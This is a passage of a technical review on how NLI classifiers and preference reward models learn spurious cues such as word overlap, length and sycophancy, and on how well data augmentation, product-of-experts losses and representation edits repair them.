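*Diversify Your Datasets* (Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues, 2019) tested whether inoculation teaches a model a general skill or only fits it to one dataset. The study generated training and test examples that differed in one respect at a time. Some examples used verbs like "lend". A promise to lend Italy some land implies a promise to lend some land to Italy, but not a promise to lend Italy. After ordinary MNLI training, BERT accepted almost every hypothesis, whether or not it followed, as the overlap heuristic predicts. Training on 4,000 new examples raised its accuracy on the hypotheses that didn't follow from near zero to about 90%.

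This repair generalized well to verbs that weren't in the new examples, but less well from simple sentences to long, complex ones. Training on complex sentences worked for both kinds. Developers who want a repair to cover complicated answers should therefore not rely on short, simple negatives.

Number problems gave a different result. BERT seemed to learn that a marriage that lasted more than 7 years also lasted more than 2, and similar inferences, when the training and test numbers came from the same range. Rozen and colleagues then trained it on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on numbers from 60 to 79 or 200 to 299, with the same sentence templates. Accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples. BERT had apparently memorized relations between particular numbers instead of learning to compare them, which a test on the original range alone would not have shown.

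### The dispute over counterfactual augmentation

All these repairs require someone to know the cue in advance, but counterfactual augmentation might not. Editors revise an example just enough to change its correct label, and developers train on both versions. Any cue the editors leave unchanged appears with both labels, so it stops predicting either one, even if nobody has noticed it.

Kaushik and colleagues hired crowdworkers to make such edits to film reviews and SNLI pairs. In the original reviews, "romantic" predicted a positive verdict and "horror" a negative one. The workers had no reason to change those words when they reversed the verdict, and adding the edited reviews to the training data broke both associations in a simple linear model.

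For inference, the researchers trained one BERT model on 8,300 mostly edited pairs and another on 8,300 ordinary pairs. On edited test pairs, the first model scored 67.1% and the second 55.4%. On ordinary test pairs, the first scored 73.5% and the second 77.8%. The edits also weakened the giveaway-word cue. A model that saw only hypotheses scored 44.0% on ordinary pairs after training on the mixed data and 60.2% after training on ordinary data alone.

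But the edited test pairs came from the same editing process as the training pairs. Kaushik and colleagues tested their film-review models on other kinds of review, where BERT gained about four to five points, but they ran no similar test for inference.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested this by training RoBERTa on the 8,300 pairs and evaluating it on MNLI, whose sentences come from a wider range of sources. The model did no better than RoBERTa trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. Adding the edited pairs to the 1,700 original pairs helped, but adding ordinary pairs helped as much. Models also continued to fail on HANS-style examples, with accuracy consistently below 3%.

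On hypotheses ending in "and false is not true", the model trained with edits did worse than one trained only on the 1,700 starting pairs. Huang and colleagues suspect the edits strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. Kaushik and colleagues' word counts support this explanation, since "no" was among the words editors inserted most often to turn an entailment into a contradiction. The edits also added little variety. The augmented set contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in an ordinary set of the same size.

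Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain how edits can remove cues and still make a model worse. Suppose a premise describes two children eating pizza, and an editor changes the hypothesis "The two children are eating" to "The two children are drinking". The label changes, so the model learns that the verb matters. But "two" appears with both labels, as an irrelevant cue would, so the model may learn to ignore numbers. It could then accept "The three children are eating" as following from the premise.

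They prove this for a linear model. If the edits change every feature that determines the label, the best model gives no weight to any cue. If the edits change only some of these features, the unedited ones become uncorrelated with the label and also get zero weight. When the real features and the cues are equally strong overall, augmentation makes the model worse if the edited features account for less than about 77% of the real features' total squared strength.

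To test this on real data, Joshi and He sorted the SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time, using 1,400 examples for each. The table shows percentage accuracy on each type of edit.

| Training data | Word swaps | Insertions | Phrase swaps | Quantifiers | Negation | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word swaps | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
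| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase swaps | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

In 11 of the 15 comparisons on an unseen type of edit, the model did worse than one trained on ordinary pairs. Training on insertions lowered accuracy on negation by 14 points. Phrase swaps transferred best. Joshi and He attribute this to phrase swaps being a broad category that includes most word swaps.

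Their experiment on yes-or-no reading questions gave a more favourable result, although they emphasize its failures. Training with one type of edit beat ordinary training in 10 of 12 comparisons on edit types not seen in training. For example, training with word swaps gave 70.8% accuracy on quantifier edits, compared with 61.0% for ordinary training. One likely reason for the difference from the SNLI experiment is that edits made up only 7% of the 9,427 training examples here, whereas the SNLI training data contained only edits and their originals. The ordinary examples may have kept the model from ignoring features that the edits didn't change.

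The same risk applies to hard negatives for reward models. If developers make every wrong maths solution by changing one number in the arithmetic, a reward model may get better at checking calculations but worse at detecting solutions that are based on a misreading of the problem. Mixing in ordinary answer pairs and varying the kinds of error should both reduce this risk. In Joshi and He's experiments, including more types of edit raised accuracy on MNLI even with the same number of training examples. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to make larger and more varied edits to film reviews, and in some settings these worked better than minimal edits by people.

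## Does it help to model the bias instead of listing counterexamples?

Developers can also change the loss instead of the training data. They first train a bias-only model, a deliberately weak model that sees only the cue or learns mostly cues, and then use its predictions to steer the training of the main model. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) describes a widely used version called a product of experts.

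### How a product of experts works

1. Developers train the bias-only model on the ordinary labels. For word overlap in language inference, Clark and colleagues gave it five features, such as whether every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. It outputs a probability b for each label.
2. They freeze the bias-only model and train the main model, whose own probabilities are p, on the combined prediction:

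p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

This multiplies the two probabilities for each label and rescales the results so they add up to 1. The loss is −log p̂ for the correct label.

3. They discard the bias-only model and use the main model alone.

Suppose there are two labels and the cue points to the correct one in 90% of training pairs. The bias-only model assigns probability 0.9 to the label the cue points to, and the main model starts at 0.5 for both. The slope of the loss with respect to the main model's log-odds has size 1 − p̂, where p̂ is the combined probability of the correct label.

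| Training pair | b for the correct label | Slope in ordinary training | Slope with the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue points to the right label | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Cue is uninformative | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cue misleads | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

In every ten pairs with the cue, nine push the main model towards using it and one pushes it away. Ordinary training gives a net push of 9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 4 towards the cue. With the partner, the net push is 9 × 0.1 − 0.9 = 0, so the main model gains nothing by learning the cue. Once the main model alone gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the slope is only 0.01 for a pair that the cue solves, but still 0.5 for a misleading pair.

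The method in effect finds the hard negatives already in the data and gives them more weight, so the data must contain some. In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) added an artificial cue to natural language inference data and found that the method's accuracy also dropped as the cue became almost perfectly reliable.

In the earlier three-input model, a partner given only the opening (cue A) leaves an independent layout cue (B) with its full weight of 2.20, as hard negatives do. When B was a copy of A, hard negatives that broke only A shifted all the weight to B. With the partner, the main model gives weight to neither cue, because the partner already accounts for everything B predicts. A product of experts could therefore protect against unlisted cues that occur together with a listed one, but not against independent ones.

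The multiplication is justified only if the cue and the rest of the input are independent given the label. Clark and colleagues tested what happens otherwise by adding a code for the label to each hypothesis, plus a second token that revealed when the code was random. When it was random, the main model learned to cancel its partner's prediction. It assigned a probability of 22.5% to the label the code indicated, compared with 33% for an unbiased model, so it counted the cue against that label. A variant called learned-mixin, which lets the main model adjust how much the partner counts, assigned 34.5%. On some real datasets, however, this variant learned to ignore the partner. Preventing that required an extra penalty, whose strength the researchers chose using the test set.

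### Naming the cue or letting a weak model find it

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, also specify the cue in advance, but they train the bias-only model and the main model at the same time. Their second method, debiased focal loss, multiplies each example's loss by (1 − b)², where b is the bias-only model's probability for the correct label. When b is 0.9, the example keeps 1% of its loss, compared with 10% under Clark and colleagues' simpler reweighting, which multiplies by 1 − b.

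Other methods work without a named cue. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) uses a copy of BERT trained on only 2,000 examples as the partner, on the theory that networks learn surface patterns first. Sanh and colleagues use TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters to BERT's 110 million, and train it on all the data.

The table compares these methods on the ordinary test, MNLI, and on HANS, a set of templates on which overlap heuristics fail half the time. All figures are percentages, with the result for ordinary BERT before each arrow and the result for the repaired model after it.

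| Method | Partner | HANS overall | True entailments accepted | False entailments rejected | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, product | Overlap features | 62.4 → 67.9 | 98 → 65 | 26 → 71 | 84.2 → 83.0 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, product | Overlap and syntax features | 61.9 → 66.3 | 98 → 96 | 25 → 37 | 84.5 → 84.2 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, focal loss | Overlap and syntax features | 61.9 → 69.3 | 98 → 90 | 25 → 49 | 84.5 → 84.0 |
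| Utama and colleagues, product | Briefly trained BERT | 61.5 → 68.5 | not given | not given | 84.5 → 80.7 |
| Sanh and colleagues, product | TinyBERT | 62.4 → 68.8 | 98 → 81 | 27 → 56 | 84.5 → 81.4 |
| Sanh and colleagues, product plus ordinary loss | TinyBERT | 62.4 → 67.9 | 98 → 95 | 27 → 41 | 84.5 → 83.3 |

Methods that don't name the bias gain about as much on HANS as methods that do, but their plain versions lose three to four points on MNLI, while the methods that name the bias lose about one point or less. A general weak model also solves many examples without relying on a shortcut, and the main model then learns less from those examples.

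Much of the improvement on false entailments comes from rejecting more pairs, whether or not the entailment is true. In Clark and colleagues' results for the broad lexical overlap heuristic, accuracy rose from 49% to 81% on false entailments but fell from 96% to 54% on true ones, so the average over both labels fell from 72.7% to 67.5%. The overall gain came from the two narrower heuristics, where Min and colleagues' counterexamples had barely improved accuracy.

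### Did the unnamed methods know what to look for?

Success on a known bias is weak evidence that a method handles unknown ones if its developers tuned it on that bias. To avoid this, Utama and colleagues chose their settings from training data alone. They wanted a bias model that was right on 60% to 70% of unseen training examples and gave more than 90% of its predictions a probability above 0.9. They based these criteria on an experiment in which BERT learned early in training to follow an artificial cue almost perfectly.

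Sanh and colleagues give no comparable rule. They compared partner sizes and mixtures of the two losses on HANS itself, so its results may have influenced their choices. The partner's size matters a great deal. With a 41-million-parameter partner, the main model rejected 97% of the false entailments in HANS but accepted only 3% of the true ones, and its MNLI accuracy fell to 28%. The partner had become so good at the task that the main model learned mainly from the partner's mistakes.

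Even without tuning on HANS, word overlap is an easy target for these methods because models learn it quickly. Sanh and colleagues sorted 1,000 of TinyBERT's most confident training errors by hand. In 43% of them, TinyBERT had predicted contradiction from a negation in the hypothesis, and in another 43% it had predicted entailment from high word overlap. Researchers already knew about both cues. A weak model like TinyBERT might not learn a cue that models pick up slowly or only with more capacity.

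Utama and colleagues also tested paraphrase detection. Their product of experts, used without specifying the bias in advance, raised the score from 17.6 to 69.4 on sentence pairs that share nearly all their words but differ in meaning. The score rose only to 61.2 with a bias model built to detect word overlap. But this test again targets word overlap, and on ordinary question pairs the version without a specified bias lowered the score for true duplicates from 87.9 to 77.4.

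Results on other inference datasets modestly support leaving the cue unnamed. Utama and colleagues trained models on MNLI with a third method, which makes the main model less confident on examples that the partner solves, and tested them on four other datasets. Naming overlap as the cue helped on two datasets and hurt on two, changing scores by at most 1.4 points. Leaving the cue unnamed helped on all four, by 0.4 to 3.0 points.

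### Does protection against one bias carry over to another?

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested whether correcting for one bias also reduces another. One of their partner models saw only the hypothesis and so learned giveaway words such as "not". Training with it in a product of experts raised accuracy by 1.7 points on MNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong, but HANS accuracy fell from 61.9% to 60.4%. Training with the overlap partner instead added 4.4 points on HANS and only 0.4 on those MNLI pairs. Using both partners added 6.2 points on HANS and 1.1 on the MNLI pairs. The method can therefore handle two biases at once if developers supply a partner for each, but there is little sign of transfer between them.

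Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) ran a broader comparison in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*. They built partner models for word overlap, hypothesis-only cues and sentence length, and used each with reweighting (R) and a product of experts (P). The table gives BERT's original accuracy and the change in percentage points.

| Test set | BERT | Overlap R | Overlap P | Hypothesis R | Hypothesis P | Length R | Length P |
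|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs a hypothesis-only model gets wrong | 72.2 | −1.3 | −0.8 | +0.4 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Pairs that contradict giveaway patterns | 73.9 | −3.3 | −3.8 | +0.8 | −0.9 | +1.3 | −0.6 |
| HANS | 63.8 | +5.4 | +7.2 | +1.9 | 0.0 | −6.9 | −4.3 |
| Misleading word combinations | 65.4 | −0.6 | −1.2 | +1.7 | +3.5 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Inferences from word meanings | 85.6 | +1.4 | +2.2 | +0.4 | −0.6 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
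| Premise and hypothesis swapped | 82.6 | −0.8 | −0.9 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −1.3 | +1.1 |
| Mismatched lengths | 82.2 | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −1.1 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Ordinary MNLI | 83.5 | +0.7 | −0.7 | +0.8 | −0.2 | −3.2 | −2.6 |

Across the seven challenge sets, 13 of the 34 results for biases that the partner didn't target improved, 20 got worse and one stayed the same. Most of the changes are small, and the set of giveaway patterns has only about 370 examples, so a loss of 3.8 points there is about 14 pairs. The drop on HANS after length debiasing is harder to attribute to chance because HANS is far larger, although its scores vary between runs. All six methods also lowered the average score on four general-purpose datasets, by 0.1 to 1.4 points.

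Liu and colleagues conclude that each method helped on the bias it targeted, but in their own figures, the product of experts with a hypothesis-only partner lowered accuracy on both hypothesis-only tests.

Combining the partners worked less well than in Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' experiment. A product with all three lowered HANS accuracy by 2.3 points, perhaps because one of them was the length partner. Liu and colleagues did better by training three reweighted models separately and combining their predictions, which raised HANS accuracy to 72.5% and worsened results on only one of the seven challenge sets. But combining models often helps anyway, and the comparison doesn't include an ensemble of three ordinary BERTs.

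### Filtering the data against a list of features

Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, return to changing the data, but they use statistics in place of handwritten counterexamples. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, to write new inference pairs, and removed those that a stronger model found doubtful. They then measured how unevenly each feature was distributed across the three labels:

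z = (p̂ − 1/3) / √((1/3)(2/3)/n)

n is the number of examples with the feature, and p̂ is the share with a given label. If "never" appears in 900 hypotheses and 450 of them are contradictions, p̂ is 0.5 and z is 10.6, far more than chance would explain. The filter goes through the data in batches and discards examples whose features have the highest z for their label. The features include single words, word pairs, sentence lengths, word overlap and the predictions of a hypothesis-only model.

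Training BERT on filtered versions of both the original MNLI pairs and the new ones raised its HANS accuracy from 54.4% to 67.7%. Its average on Liu and colleagues' challenge sets rose from 71.2% to 75.4%, and it did no worse on any of them. This broader improvement may come from filtering many features at once. However, the filtered dataset was almost twice as large as the original, and a stronger model than BERT had checked the new pairs, so more and better data may explain part of the gain. The filtered features also cover the main biases that the tests target.

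A language model used to write hard negatives may reproduce the cues they are meant to counter. After ordinary fine-tuning on SNLI, Wu and colleagues' generator reproduced the dataset's cues so closely that the filter would have removed about 85% of its output, so they had to train it specifically to avoid those cues.

Combining the filtered data with a product of experts also raised HANS accuracy from 63.4% to 68.8%. Larger models gained less. RoBERTa-large improved from 75.7% to 78.7% on HANS and by about one point on the challenge sets.

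### How much an ordinary model can do

All these gains look less impressive beside the results in *Generalization in NLI* (Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers, 2021). Published HANS scores for ordinary BERT range from 50.0% to 62.5%. Bhargava and colleagues trained the same model with their own code for four passes through MNLI. It averaged 69% on HANS over 16 runs, about as much as the best repaired models in the first comparison, and still scored 84% on MNLI. Gains of five to seven points are therefore meaningful only against a baseline from the same study, and some might shrink if researchers trained the baseline for longer.

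Larger models did better still, with 77.8% for BERT-large and 82.1% for RoBERTa-large. Size helped only above a threshold, since BERT models with 4 to 42 million parameters all stayed near 50%. Liu and colleagues also found that stronger models did better. Without any debiasing, the average on the challenge sets was 72.4% for BERT and 81.5% for RoBERTa-large.

Bhargava and colleagues also tried HEX, which removes from the main model's representation whatever a naive model has learned. It scored 50.6% on HANS and only 56% on MNLI. Because the model also failed at the ordinary task, the result is weak evidence about whether removing a bias this way could work. In another experiment, they trained RoBERTa-large on MNLI examples that it found hard. It did well on both MNLI and HANS with about 25% of the training data, then lost its HANS performance when they added another 13%. They found no such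 subset for BERT.

### Is the cue gone or only unused?

A good HANS score doesn't show that a model has stopped using word overlap as a cue. Bhargava and colleagues took examples on which their trained models had low confidence and scrambled letters in 30% of the content words. This reduced the word overlap, yet the models predicted entailment more often. BERT's accuracy rose by 18 to 36 points on true entailments and fell by 10 to 29 points on contradictions. One explanation they suggest is that the models relied on the remaining overlap when the scrambling obscured subtler evidence.

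Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, examined debiased models with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from another model's internal vectors. Their linear probe was trained to predict whether all the words of the hypothesis appeared in the premise, using only the vector that BERT normally passes to its final layer. Half the examples had this property.

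Because a probe can memorize examples, they also measured how efficiently it learned. The probe predicts each block of answers after training on the earlier blocks, and the researchers count the bits needed to correct its predictions. With two equally common answers, a useless probe needs one bit per example. Compression is the useless probe's total number of bits divided by the actual probe's total, so higher values mean the property is easier to extract.

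The more successful the debiasing, the easier it tended to be to extract the cue from the model. Compression was 3.2 (about 0.31 bits per example) for ordinary BERT and 4.9 (0.20 bits) for a model debiased with focal loss and a TinyBERT partner. The probe's accuracy rose from 88.8% to 93.0%, while the model's accuracy at rejecting false entailments with overlapping words rose from 39% to 74%. For the subsequence heuristic, compression rose from 3.2 to 4.7 and accuracy on false entailments rose from 7% to 58%.

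A repaired model can represent word overlap without treating it as evidence of entailment. It may check word order carefully whenever two sentences share all their words, which requires detecting the overlap. Or it may learn to cancel the prediction of the bias model it was trained with, as in Clark and colleagues' artificial example, which also requires representing the cue.

A successful probe shows that information is available in a form the probe can use, but not that the model's output depends on it. A failed linear probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, since it may be there in a more complicated form. To find out whether a model uses a cue, researchers have to change the cue and measure the effect on the output, as Alavi did.

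Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found the reverse case, in which a network represents the right feature but barely uses it. They reused Shah and colleagues' joined pictures, where networks had relied entirely on the simpler half. A logistic regression trained on the network's frozen features could still recover the class of the more complex half with high accuracy when that half was another digit or a piece of clothing. It was much less accurate when that half was a car or truck.

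They found the same with birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. A network trained only on matching backgrounds scored 38.4% on its worst group of ordinary test images. When the test images had a plain grey background instead, it scored 94%, nearly as high as a network that had never seen a misleading background. It had learned to recognize the birds, but the background influenced its predictions more. Pretraining on ImageNet probably helped these networks.

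The model can therefore be repaired by retraining only its last layer on a small set of examples in which the cue and the label are unrelated. On standard tests, Kirichenko and colleagues used this method to match or beat methods that need much more compute. Retraining on new examples worked better than reusing the original training data.

If a preference reward model computes its score from a final linear layer, we could retrain that layer in the same way, using a few balanced answer pairs for each known cue. But we can only balance the pairs for a cue we know about. In Li and colleagues' car pictures, retraining the last layer against one cue widened the gap for the other. The earlier layers also still represent the old cue, so later training on unbalanced data could give it weight again.

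## When a reward model is trained against named biases, what happens to the rest?

Developers who repair a preference reward model usually start from a list of known biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) covers five: length, structure (such as bulleted lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

### Pairs that differ in one bias

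To measure a bias, the researchers needed pairs of answers that differed in that bias and little else. GPT-4o answered a question and then rewrote its answer to add, for example, jargon. Rewriting can also change other things, such as polish, so GPT-4o rewrote the jargon-filled version back into plain language. The researchers compared the two rewrites and ignored the original. They made 100 pairs per bias and had three people judge each pair.

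Four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference dataset, disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half. The models preferred the longer answer 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. The models also chose the structured answer 89.5% of the time, but people liked structure about as much, so a strong preference isn't always a mistake.

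In the training data, these cues were only weakly linked to annotators' choices. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, annotators chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer used it, and the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one was structured. On the test pairs, the five biases had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's.

### Adding the bias to rejected answers

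To repair the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took Skywork pairs in which neither answer showed a given bias and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected one. These edits target a named feature, unlike the general counterfactual edits whose value is in dispute. They then fine-tuned the models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each bias, mixing in some ordinary examples for the structure and jargon biases. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

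| Bias | Preference for the biased answer | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Hard negative training clearly brought the reward models closer to human judgement only on vagueness and jargon. The original models favoured structure and sycophancy no more than people did, so reducing those preferences could only move the models away from human judgement. Every edited answer in the new training data was a rejected one, and the data included no hard positives to limit the penalty on these features. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

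GPT-4o followed the same kind of rewriting instructions for the training and test pairs, so these results mainly establish generalization at level 1, to new examples of the trained cue. They also cover some of level 2, since jargon about blood pressure uses different words from jargon about software.

Bharadwaj and colleagues don't report testing any model on a bias left out of its training. They could have tested each model repaired for one bias on the other four. They also trained one set of models on length, jargon and vagueness together, which left structure and sycophancy as held-out biases, but they give results only for the three trained biases. Joint training reduced the preference for longer answers by 14.9 points, about as much as separate training did, with half as many length examples. Training against one bias may have helped reduce the others, or 500 examples may be enough.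 For vagueness, joint training worked less well than separate training.

### What earlier repairs left behind

Some of today's reward models already include repairs of this kind. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent models that rank near the top of the RewardBench 2 benchmark, plus an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model. It found that biases involving length, overconfidence and sycophancy persist.

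To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues used school maths problems with three answers each: a correct one of about 171 words, a wrong one of about 184 and a padded correct one of about 477. An unbiased model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. The DeBERTa model did much better when it was padded. Several newer models did worse with padding, so they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this created the opposite bias. This would correspond to b falling below zero in the toy model, where b is the bonus for a stock opening.

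To test overconfidence, the researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of correct answers, which lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. To test sycophancy, they took questions that a reward model had answered correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

Fein and colleagues also describe two biases that were new for reward models. The first is sensitivity to position. Accuracy varied by 2% to 28%, depending on the model, when the correct answer moved within a list of options. The second is a preference for the writing style of particular language models. The researchers measured how much more probable an answer was under one language model than under a panel of others, then correlated that with the reward. The average correlation was only about 0.1 in magnitude, but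 reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. A correlation of 0.4 would account for about 16% of the variation in how a reward model ranks answers.

These findings show that a reward model can rank near the top after such curation and still have several biases. They don't prove that fixing length caused the other biases, because nobody compared the same models before and after the fix.

### Subtracting a direction

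Fein and colleagues' own repair changes the vector h that the reward model computes for an answer just before the final layer turns h into a score. It doesn't retrain the model.

1. They collect answers with the bias and matching answers without it, such as padded and concise solutions to the same problems.
2. They subtract the average vector of the second group from that of the first and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p, called a probe.
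3. For each new answer, they remove the part of h that lies along p:

h′ = h − α(p · h)p

With the strength α at its normal value of 1 and a linear final layer with weights w, the score falls by (w · p)(p · h). If the model adds half a point for each unit along the length direction, a padded answer at 4 units loses 2 points and a concise answer at 1 unit loses half a point. If the model penalizes length, w · p is negative, so both scores rise, and the padded answer's score rises more than the concise one's.

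If another cue moves h by a vector q, the correction changes that cue's effect on the score from w · q to w · q − (w · p)(p · q). When q is at right angles to p, the effect stays the same. The correction therefore carries over only to cues that the model represents in a similar direction. Transfer between cues in the three-input model also depended on overlap, through the shared "looks careful" feature.

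Overlap can also do harm, which is why the correction works poorly on sycophancy. The model represents agreeing with a user who is right in much the same way as agreeing with a user who is wrong. Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce the harmful agreement without reducing the helpful kind or causing other losses. They argue that preferences for a model's style are also hard to correct with a single direction, because the style signal has many sources and changes with the prompt. Length, hedging and position have a simpler main direction. But this division partly restates the results, since the researchers define simple biases as those a linear correction can fix.

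Even for a simple bias, the direction being removed can contain useful information. In one experiment, each answer carried a label of low, medium or high confidence, and the measure was the correlation between the reward model preferring high confidence and having picked the right answer. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Removing them at half strength left the second model's correlation at 0.35.

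Fein and colleagues write that the method generalizes out of distribution, by which they mean to new data for the same bias (level 1). They built the length probe from maths answers, and it reduced the correlation between length and reward in the DeBERTa model from 0.61 to 0.07 on RewardBench 2, whose prompts cover a wide range of subjects.

The hedging probe offers some evidence for level 2 because it was built from a single phrase but apparently affected other ways of hedging. When the original and corrected models preferred different answers on RewardBench 2, GPT-5.1 rated the corrected models' choices as expressing more uncertainty. Average accuracy on the benchmark was 70.1% before the corrections and 69.3% after the length correction. All these tests applied each probe to the bias it was built for, so they provide no evidence about level 3 or 4.

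*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) finds neurons that correlate with five known cues and replaces their activations with median values. It leaves other biases, such as a preference for lists, to future work.

### Several shortcuts in one loss

A longer list of cues might leave fewer gaps. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, train against several cues at once with a method called PRISM. Simple rules measure length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates features such as tone, sycophancy and creativity. In slightly simplified form, the loss for a pair is:

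L = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) − λ₁K) + λ₂ Σ_j ρ_j²

K measures how alike the two answers are on the listed cues. It is 1 when they match exactly and approaches 0 as they differ more. The first term therefore requires a larger score gap when the cues can't explain the preference. The effect is small, since λ₁ never exceeds 0.1. If the chosen answer scores one point higher, the loss is 0.34 for a fully matched pair and 0.31 for a fully mismatched one.

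In the second term, ρ_j is the correlation between the scores and cue j within a training batch. Because the correlation is squared, the term penalizes a reward model for favoring short responses as much as for favoring long ones. Hard negatives alone don't protect against overcorrection in this way. But the listed features include helpfulness, which a reward model is supposed to reward, so suppressing its correlation with the scores may remove some of what the model should learn.

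On RewardBench, the PRISM model scored 87.8%, compared with 84.7% for a model from the project that assembled PRISM's training data. On RM-Bench, the scores it gave responses barely correlated with length, tone or sycophancy, whereas an ordinary reward model's scores correlated with all three. But PRISM was trained against all three cues, so this is again level 1. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their method benefits from knowing the shortcuts in advance.

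Their overall accuracy figures include problems outside the list, but most don't isolate an unlisted cue. The hard comparisons in RM-Bench come closest to doing so. The correct answer in these has a plainer style than the wrong one, which may be longer or more elaborately formatted. Of those two cues, only length was on the list. The PRISM model scored 46.9% on the hard comparisons, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, and 90.6% on the easy ones, where style favours the correct answer. Five of the twelve other reward models scored higher on the hard comparisons, with a best of 53.0%.

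The gap of almost 44 points means style still strongly influences the PRISM model, whether through formatting or some remaining effect of length. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary model trained on the same data, so PRISM may have narrowed the gap without closing it. This result is discouraging but indirect evidence about level 4.

A near-zero correlation between length and reward can also be misleading because it mixes answers to different prompts. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) re-tested another published length correction on five reward models. Across all prompts in one dataset, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, all four newer models ended up penalizing length, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction.

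### Learning the exceptions by heart

Hard negatives are exceptions to a rule the reward model has learned, such as "longer answers are better". A model can fit them by changing the rule or memorizing the exceptions. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) studies memorization from ordinary preference data.

They trained 25 copies of a small reward model on different parts of the same dataset, so that each answer pair was in the training data for 20 copies but not for the other five. A pair's memorization score is the average probability that the 20 copies assign to the correct ranking, minus the average for the other five. A pair with averages of 0.9 and 0.3 would score 0.6, meaning that the models rank it correctly mainly because they were trained on it. They then looked for features that predicted high scores. They used two datasets, one with 57,900 pairs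 and one with 137,000. The smaller one is also called PRISM but is unrelated to Ye and colleagues' method.

In the first dataset, which contains answers from 21 language models, which model wrote an answer was among the strongest predictors. The reward models learned to favour certain writers. When a person had preferred an answer from a less favoured writer, the reward models did moderately worse if they had trained on that pair and much worse if they hadn't. The pattern was similar for length and refusals. The reward models applied the usual preference for long, compliant answers to new pairs and memorized many of the cases that went against it.

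In the second dataset, much of the memorization involved people with at most a secondary education, almost all of whom had joined in a later round of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues attribute this to how the dataset was collected. Those people may also have had different tastes, although the study found no difference in their English proficiency or the topics they discussed.

A reward model that memorizes its hard negatives could reach a low loss on them and still fail at level 1. But Verhoeven and colleagues didn't add any hard negatives, and Bharadwaj and colleagues' improvement on new questions shows that a repair can do more than make the model memorize its examples. Verhoeven and colleagues also found associations, which don't prove what caused the models' preferences, and their estimate is noisy because it relies on five held-out copies per pair. A smaller experiment with a larger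 model led to the same conclusions.

The result on writer identity and Fein and colleagues' style correlations both strengthen the earlier concern that a reward model might learn to recognize the language model that wrote its hard negatives. Developers could reduce this risk by having the same language model rewrite the preferred answers too. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for their test pairs but not their training pairs.

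### Looking beyond the list

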